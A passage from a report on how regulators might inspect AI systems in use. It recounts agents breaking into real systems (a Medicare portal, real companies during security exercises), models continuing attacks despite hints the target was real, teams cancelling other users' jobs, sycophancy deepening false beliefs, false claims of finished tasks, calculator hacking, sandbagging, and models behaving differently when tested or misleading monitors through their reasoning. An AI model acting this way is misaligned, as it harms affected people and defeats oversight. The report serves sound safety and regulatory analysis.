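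Some failures also depend on the length of the conversation. The summaries of severe cases describe an assistant confirming claims of persecution over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, as the user went from a first suspicion to believing in an elaborate plot. Most patterns of false belief escalated like this within the conversation. Users who wanted moral judgments tended to keep asking for verdicts on one situation, and the potential for harm usually stayed about the same. A test that sends one question and grades one reply could therefore catch some of the moral judgments but would miss how a false belief grows.

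This is the clearest latent failure among these cases, although it lies only partly in the model. The assistant rarely made things up outright. More often, the user sought agreement, received it, and built on it. The harm occurs only when the model readily agrees and the person keeps returning to the same idea.

Complaints would not have exposed it either. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, but below average when they had taken an action they later regretted. A regulator that waited for complaints would therefore hear much less from users who still believed what the assistant had told them than from users with regrets.

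Once researchers know the pattern, they can reproduce much of it. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 3,600 artificial conversations in which the next reply might be harmful, and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. An inspector could run similar prompts on any chatbot to see whether it can behave this way. But because these prompts are chosen to provoke harmful replies, the inspector would need usage logs to learn how often the chatbot gives such replies to real users.

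Even the rates from the logs are approximate. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as severe. The initial filter missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations, and the researchers saw each conversation without the same user's earlier ones. The results cover only one company's consumer product. Rates for the lender's agent would be different, since its customers write about loans and seldom stay for fifty messages.

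### People who stop checking

The lender relies on its staff to catch the agent's mistakes. If they accept whatever the system recommends, the human oversight described in the vendor's technical file does not happen. *Overreliance* means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. It is an environment failure even if the model makes no more mistakes than its developer promised.

The rate at which staff accept a system's recommendations is a poor measure of how well they catch its errors. Suppose the scoring program gives the hardship team 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and the team accepts 190, an agreement rate of 95%. If all ten rejected recommendations were wrong, the team caught half of the errors. If nine of the ten were correct, it caught one error in 20 and created nine new ones. The lender's monthly report would show 95% in both cases, so an inspector has to know which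 recommendations were wrong to tell them apart.

Sharma and colleagues rated consumer conversations for a related problem, *reliance and dependency*, meaning that users needed the assistant to cope with daily life. They analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of it. Almost all the patterns they found involved frequent consultation, and many involved compulsive use. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter had lost or rejected other people who might have supported them. Stronger reliance was associated with more disempowerment potential and more signs that this potential had turned into harm.

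These users were asking for help with their own lives, so a regulator can't use the figures to estimate how often a loan officer approves a bad recommendation. Staff answer to managers and have targets to meet. A loan officer who could judge a case alone may still accept the system's score because sixty more cases are waiting. The consumer study does suggest that satisfaction surveys are a poor check on reliance, since users often rated the more worrying conversations highly.

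The easiest way to measure overreliance by staff is to give them a batch of old cases, some with recommendations the inspector has deliberately made wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they correct. This takes a room and a day and doesn't affect the live service. Staff who know they are being tested will probably take more care than usual, so the test is likely to understate overreliance. To measure it under normal working conditions, the inspector would have to sample real decisions, judge each again from scratch, and note how many seconds the officer spent on it.

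### An agent nobody had released

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public files, though OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

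The failure came partly from the agent's persistence and partly from its environment. Nobody had asked the agent to break in anywhere, but when one route to the data failed, it looked for another. A laboratory test could reveal that tendency by using an imitation portal and a task that the agent can't finish honestly. The environment contributed because the agent was connected to real government websites, the portal had a weakness, and OpenAI had left out safeguards that might have stopped the attempt.

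A documentation review could have shown that OpenAI ran agents with fewer safeguards on a network that reached the outside world, though it couldn't have predicted the date or target of the incident. That combination is alarming enough to justify questions. But a regulator that inspected only products on the market would never have reviewed those documents, because this agent wasn't on the market.

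The logs recorded the incident, but nobody found it for weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed the message the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government had made it public by September 24, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticised OpenAI's response.

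In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but had again taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. Testers can imitate these cases, but they can't calculate a failure rate from the list, because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed or how many tasks agents finished without trouble.

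For Medicare, a right to inspect would have been worth less than a duty on OpenAI to search its own logs and report quickly. No regulator could have read billions of runs on a visit. The Australian government's review of the incident, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, has a section on reporting obligations. (PM&C is the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.)

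### Groups of agents

Companies increasingly run several agents together, and the way these agents interact can cause the group to fail even when each would behave well alone. Researchers have repeatedly produced such failures in simulation, so they don't appear only when the system is in use.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of agents using the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

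No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

Staying within $1,000 allowed only 14 treatments, which would catch at most half of the cases, so the agents had to decide how much to favour safety over cost.

A lone agent did the whole job, while in a team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer agent. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times for each model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the lone agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

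Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely than lone agents to take these steps. Across all five models, lone agents scored 24 points better than teams. When the researchers compared runs that were alike on all three steps, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is strong evidence for the explanation but not proof, because something else about a run might affect both the checking and the final score.

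The results of the remedies also support this. Group chats and peer review among agents didn't reliably help. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

Results on one task may not predict results on another. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A regulator that had tested Mythos Preview teams only on the recommender would have been badly wrong about the sepsis program. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less in this task, consistently accounting for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

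The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve and made the users share a scarce resource. Their 77 scenarios involved a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging software changes, and group orders or bookings. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that acted for everyone, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family.

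Teams did worse than the coordinator in every environment. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Many agents in large teams never acted. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

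Agents built on GPT and Qwen models instead cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it. A regulator that looked only at total output would therefore have counted the behaviour as an improvement and missed the harm to other users.

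At the clinic, urgent patients' agents had to find appointments in a full calendar and rebook the people they displaced. Success depended heavily on whether patients gave all the relevant facts in one call. When they did, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded in 92.8% of cases and the coordinator in 96.8%. When the facts arrived over two to five calls, the teams succeeded in 56.9% and the coordinator in 92.6%. A simulation in which every caller gave all the facts at once would have missed most of that model's problem. Building a realistic simulation requires knowing how patients actually call, and listening to a morning of calls is an easy way to find out.

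When Opus 5 teams failed patients whose facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run in 80% of cases, but no agent had made the booking. Instructions to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

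Two more experiments show why testing agents one at a time isn't enough. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents divided their requests between services with limited capacity. In some groups, all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. Two of the models chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both arrangements, but the groups' results differed markedly. An auditor who measured only those rates would have seen almost no difference between a group that worked and one that didn't. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found a similar problem with traffic warnings. Agents built on the same model tend to react alike to the same forecast, so they can all avoid a road that has room for them. The paper's first recommendation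 is to test populations of agents.

Both of the larger studies also produced their failures without real patients or customers. This is evidence against the claim that group failures appear only in deployment, and it suggests that firms should have to simulate a team of agents before running it. However, Srinivasan and colleagues used tasks in which earlier work had already found a gap, and made it impossible to meet both goals, so the gaps can't be read as estimates for ordinary work. A firm can also simulate only the agents it knows about. If a clinic's patients bring agents from five companies, none of those companies can properly test the agents together, but the clinic could, and so could a regulator with access to all five.

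### The cheapest inspection for each failure

For each failure, the table first gives the least intrusive method that has a reasonable chance of finding it. The last column shows what only records or observation of the real system could add.

| Failure | Cause | Cheapest inspection likely to find it | What live inspection adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed threshold, prompt or permission, as at the lender | Environment | Documentation review of a dated export of the current settings | Proof that the export matches what is running |
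| Retired instructions return after an update, as with Grok | Environment, possibly made worse by training | Test of the complete system before each update | What the system did while the update was live |
| A model flatters its users, as with GPT-4o | Model | Documentation review to spot the missing test, then black-box access to run it | The effect of memory and long use |
| False beliefs grow over a long conversation | Model and user together | Black-box tests with long simulated conversations | How often it happens, and to whom |
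| Staff accept wrong recommendations | Environment: workload, habit or trust | Exercise with planted errors | Behaviour under a real workload |
| An agent enters a system without permission, as with Medicare | Model and environment | Documentation review of agents' network access, then a test with an imitation target | Whether it has already happened |
| Agents in a team leave safety to one another | Environment: how the firm divides the work | Simulation of the team on its actual task | Whether the team in service matches the simulated one |
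| Agents for different users compete for something scarce | Environment: shared resources without clear rules | Simulation with a realistic population of agents and users | Which agents really meet, and how people use them |

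## Do models behave differently in tests than in real use?

Several of the cheaper inspections in that table are tests or simulations, which help only if a model behaves in them roughly as it does with customers. A model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave differently. It could refuse a dangerous request from a tester but grant the same request from a member of the public, and the test report would then make it look safer than it is.

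Researchers measure whether a model can distinguish a test from real use, whether its output mentions the distinction unprompted, and whether its behavior then changes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on up to 37 open models, whose weights anyone can download. It found little evidence that models that scored high on one measure also scored high on others, as only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. A company that gives a regulator a single figure for evaluation awareness should therefore say what it measured.

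### Telling a test from real use

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Some were chats and others sessions with coding agents. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the person seemed to have a genuine need for the answer. The researchers picked the questions separately for each model from a list of 20, because questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another.

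All 12 models could tell the difference fairly well. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and their scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. All three companies have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher.

Whether a model classes a transcript as a test depends on what it is asked, though. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work as tests when asked about the motive behind the task, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked where they came from. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of useful work. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That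 assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to build a test that models wouldn't recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used one model to play the user and invent the results of tool calls while another model worked on a task. They copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then summarised the tasks from real Claude Code sessions by the institute's staff and ran the same tasks through the simulation.

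When three Claude models had to pick which of two transcripts was simulated, two did worse than chance. The third, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. So simulations can imitate ordinary office work well enough to fool these models.

The institute was really trying to find out whether a model working inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. All the Claude models could distinguish the test scenarios from the staff's real sessions, often because the work in the scenarios was so sensitive. Souly and colleagues call this *task-driven* awareness, as opposed to *environment-driven* awareness, which comes from unrealistic surroundings such as a suspiciously convenient tool. Better engineering can reduce the environmental clues, but it can't make an unusual opportunity for sabotage look like routine work.

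A test that triggers task-driven awareness can still be a fair guide to a model's behaviour in real use, because the same sensitive task would presumably trigger the same awareness there. The test is a poorer guide when the real task lacks the clue that triggered the awareness. For example, an inspector who offers the lender's agent a bribe will learn how it responds to bribes, but little about how it treats a customer who has lost her job.

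### What a model says about being tested

The institute also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test unprompted. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The models often went on to treat the situation as real, so these figures don't measure how often they believed they were being tested. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning, so this is very weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test.

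A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized one, even when regulators have full transcripts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a simple detector that used the internal activations of six open models. At its best layer in each model, the detector distinguished test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But when another model read the replies to 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, it found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The detector's score for a prompt was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention a test.

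Companies and evaluators still rely on models' statements about being tested, because these are easy to count. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one advanced model because the model talked so often about being tested. Forkast reported that Apollo Research found such statements in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have recognized tests less often, or it may just have said so less often when it did.

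It is more useful to compare how often a model mentions testing during tests with how often it does so in real use. The developer of a model called Beam makes this comparison in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam mentioned testing about as often in its safety tests as with real users, except in a test of "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This gives more reason to distrust the jailbreak test than the others, though the report adds that a model can be aware it is being tested without saying so.

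### Does awareness change what a model does?

In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same requests in English and five Indian languages, changing only a short note at the start. A note saying that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points. A note saying that replies were logged for service quality raised it by 2.5 points, and one saying that an AI safety team reviewed the logs raised it by 7.1. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 3.9 points under the safety evaluation note.

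These models didn't have to work out that they were being tested, because the note said so. The note may also have made them more cautious by suggesting that their replies mattered. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with various introductions. The models complied 18.0% of the time with no introduction, 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If any hint that the reply matters makes a model more careful, a rise in refusals after the word "evaluation" doesn't prove that models behave better in tests than in real use.

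Other researchers have found little effect. Garg and colleagues report that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) concluded that stated awareness has only a limited influence on behaviour. They also cite Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who tested 25 models for a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily a model complies depending on whether it thinks its answers are being observed. Only five had a gap above 1%.

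Results from simulated robots are harder to interpret. In *SayDo* (2026), the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Suspecting a test may have made the model safer, or the most obvious hazards may have prompted both suspicion and care. In one episode, a model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, but it poured after guessing that this test "probably wants the pour done".

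The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes how models behave comes from experiments that remove it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments that tested models for covert actions, which are things a model does without its user's knowledge. Reasoning about the test could reduce these actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) also says that awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests.

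These findings don't really conflict, because Knecht and colleagues studied what models say unprompted, while Garg and colleagues told models outright that they were being tested. The effect of knowing about a test also varies by model and behaviour. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that telling models about an evaluation made them take fewer risky actions, but also made them slightly more likely to underperform on purpose. In a test of dangerous skills, a deliberately poor score could make a model look safer than it is. A regulator therefore can't correct every test result for awareness by the same amount.

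### Replaying real conversations

One way around the problem is to use real prompts instead of writing test prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-step method for doing this, called deployment simulation.

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
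2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the definition of each kind of misbehaviour, count how often it occurs in the replies, and use that rate as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same definitions to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The fifth step sets this apart from most safety testing, because it can show that the forecast was wrong.

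The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and had a model count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using written instructions for each kind. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine were closer to deception, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it.

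The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. A customer-service agent like the lender's would usually fall into that last group, so these results provide little direct evidence about it.

The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real results. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, replaced them on April 20 after improving the method, and first looked at the results the next day. It made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

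| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have done a task when it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
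| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is a success because OpenAI could have known before release that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The second row covers the lender's problem, an agent that says it has passed on a case when it hasn't. In ChatGPT, about one reply in 390 contained this sort of false claim.

### How good were the forecasts?

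Williams and colleagues first checked whether deployment simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours that both methods covered and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

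Those percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for deployment simulation and 7 out of 13 for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score on the prompts, so they couldn't predict any change. With the smaller changes included, deployment simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the challenging prompts on 16, a much narrower gap.

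The simulation did worse against a simple baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay as it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The baseline was hard to beat because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. However, regulators care most about the rates that change, and nobody knows before release which those will be.

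The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. For example, someone might ask what a trip would cost at current prices and receive a figure that looks researched when the model had only added up some numbers. The arithmetic may be correct, but the failure is relevant to alignment because the model misleads the user about where the answer came from.

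Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. In a post quoted by the forum commenter Jayjader, OpenAI traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and said that calculator hacking accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour in use. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release using GPT-5 conversations, their automatic search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have used the method to catch it before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it is the only new kind of misbehaviour the search has had a chance to find in ChatGPT.

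For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, which is too low but much closer.

To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Most of the forecast error remained, so it could not have come mainly from GPT-5.4's users asking different things from GPT-5.2's. The model and the conversations now matched real use, so the remaining error had to come from the software around the model. The team suspects that it generated the replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since corrected this. It estimates that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

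Even OpenAI, with its own model and its own users' messages, got a badly wrong answer because the copy of the system didn't match the real one closely enough. An outside inspector who rebuilds a company's system from its documents should expect to do no better.

Real use is harder to copy in a test when the AI system uses tools. To replay the lender's conversations, an inspector would need each customer's account as it stood on the day, and couldn't let an untested agent reschedule real loans. OpenAI has a second model invent the tools' responses instead. It tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees used a coding agent. When the second model had little to go on, a judge mistook its version for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database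 of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. An outside inspector would need the company's help to get nearly all of these.

### Tests are easy to spot

Williams and colleagues also measured how artificial ordinary tests look. They had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of the model taking several well-known tests of ability and alignment, along with its real and simulated conversations. The copies labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and, according to Digital Today, 5.12% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations mislabelled as evaluations involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework.

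The clues were often trivial, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". This explains how the same kind of model can recognise nearly every standard test but not the UK institute's imitation of office work.

The gap was much wider in the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, which is 67 to 1,489 times as often. *Metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of alignment tests. On all these measures, the simulation's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

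That comparison slightly favors the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue an older model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote a transcript affects how real the transcript looks to other models, and that replacing as many as nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect.

### A version for outsiders

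Regulators rarely have a company's user conversations, so the OpenAI team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent data. In about 64% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave worse, compared with 50% for guessing. When the grader couldn't see the models' reasoning, which companies usually hide from outsiders, the average error for deceptive behaviours was a factor of 3.1 rather than 2.5, although that difference could be due to chance.

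An agency with black-box access and some computing power could therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common in a chatbot without seeing private logs. That rough idea would be a poor basis for a fine, because WildChat's conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for other companies' models or for agents.

### What replay can't find

Past conversations contain only what people asked earlier models to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some of the company's staff began using a model trained for very long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. People give a more capable model harder jobs and let it work unsupervised for longer, so past conversations become less useful the more a new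 model differs from earlier ones.

Deployment simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. Earlier replies come from the old model, so the method can't show a user and the new model gradually leading each other astray, as in the long conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts in early trials. But GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance three times as often as forecast, and it would be useful to know how much of that error came from simulating only one reply.

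Replaying conversations is also likely to miss very rare failures. A million replayed conversations would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including a disaster that happens once in ten million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents the method as an addition to the company's targeted tests for the worst cases.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

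Most research on evaluation awareness concerns models that correctly recognise a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models mistook real systems for part of a test. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information belonging to a fictional company. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

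In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they mistook those targets for part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in the September assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of information it had received from its tools, in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. But during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly said the system was real in only about 1% of its steps. In 72% it described what it saw as part of a simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the system was real.

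Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real. At one point, the hints raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued with its plan about as often as before. It gave up the plan only when told outright in a message that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

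Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, decided it was a complete copy, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. It carried on in most reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a security exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. It has now built one, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

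In every harmful run of this test, the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. The simulation therefore can't show whether the newer models would stop if the systems were real or reason their way to the same mistake as Mythos 5. It does show that suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. A tester who worries only about models behaving better when they suspect a test could miss one that becomes reckless because it thinks nothing is at stake.

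### Reading logs and sending test prompts

Reading the lender's production logs and writing to its agent as a customer are both live inspection, but they provide different kinds of evidence.

The logs record what the agent did when nobody was inspecting it. Customers wrote the messages, so they contained no tester's wording for the model to recognise, and an inspector can count how often something went wrong. The model might still have occasionally suspected a test, as copies of GPT-5.2 did with about one in 20 real conversations. The logs also can't show how the agent would handle a situation that hasn't come up yet.

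An inspector also can't rely on the model's explanations in the logs. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model hadn't described the harm in its reasoning. An inspector should therefore have the logs checked twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without.

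Finding the right logs can also be difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents because it had overlooked a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found all four and nothing else as serious.

Test prompts let the inspector choose the situation, such as a customer who has lost her job or one who hints at it in broken English, without waiting for a real case. Sending them to the running service also tests the real prompt, permissions and threshold, including any setting the lender forgot to mention. This removes most of what Souly and colleagues call environment-driven clues that the model is being tested, but the task-driven clues remain because the inspector still made up the customer. Even a hundred good answers to invented messages can't be used to estimate how the agent treats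 the public.

Tests and logs are more useful together. Suppose the agent refers 95 of 100 invented customers in difficulty to the hardship team, but the logs show that it referred only 70 of 100 similar real ones. It may have recognised the test, or the inspector may have written clearer messages than worried customers do. The inspector can check by replaying the real messages, word for word, through a copy of the agent that can't change any accounts. If the copy refers about 70, the difference lies in the messages, and the inspector should trust the logs over the invented customers. If it refers 95, the wording can't be the reason, and the inspector should next check whether the copy has the same settings the agent had when those customers wrote.

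## What have data-protection authorities found by inspecting AI in use?

An inspector needs a legal right to see both the lender's logs and its settings in order to compare them. Data-protection authorities have had such a right for years, because data-protection law covers any system that handles information about identifiable people. Article 58(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an authority demand information, carry out audits, and obtain access to personal data, premises and data-processing equipment. A separate EU directive and national laws cover police work, and they also give the authorities powers to investigate.

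In Britain, section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the ICO compel an organisation to undergo an audit by issuing an assessment notice. The notice can require the organisation to admit inspectors, make staff available for interview and let the inspectors observe its processing of personal data, so it can authorise live inspection. Section 129 covers audits carried out with the organisation's consent.

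### A "high" rating in Wales

The ICO's first audit of police facial recognition was consensual. *Live* facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers when a similarity score reaches a threshold. *Retrospective* facial recognition compares a face from an existing image, such as a CCTV still, with a database. South Wales Police used both, while the audit of Gwent Police covered only retrospective recognition.

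According to the ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025), the auditors read selected policies, interviewed staff on site and remotely, inspected selected records, watched demonstrations of the technology and reviewed further evidence online. They also observed a pilot in which officers used a mobile device to identify people they had stopped.

Both kinds of recognition received a "high" assurance rating, the best result the auditors gave. The auditors made 17 recommendations, two of them high priority and none urgent. The main weaknesses they published were inconsistent records of how long the police kept data, poor version control and policies that were overdue for review. They could have found all of these by reviewing documents alone. The demonstrations and interviews may have given them more confidence in the positive findings, such as the finding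 that South Wales officers talked to the public during live deployments.

The audit's scope included whether the systems' design met "expectations of fairness and accuracy", but the published summary contains no error rates. In a blog post about the audit, the ICO (2025) explained that its audits focus on governance and the use of personal information "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology". A high rating therefore means that the police had suitable procedures and appeared to follow them. A demonstration wouldn't have established the error rates, because watching a system recognise a few faces reveals little about how many it would miss in a crowd.

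### The bias that nobody reported to the regulator

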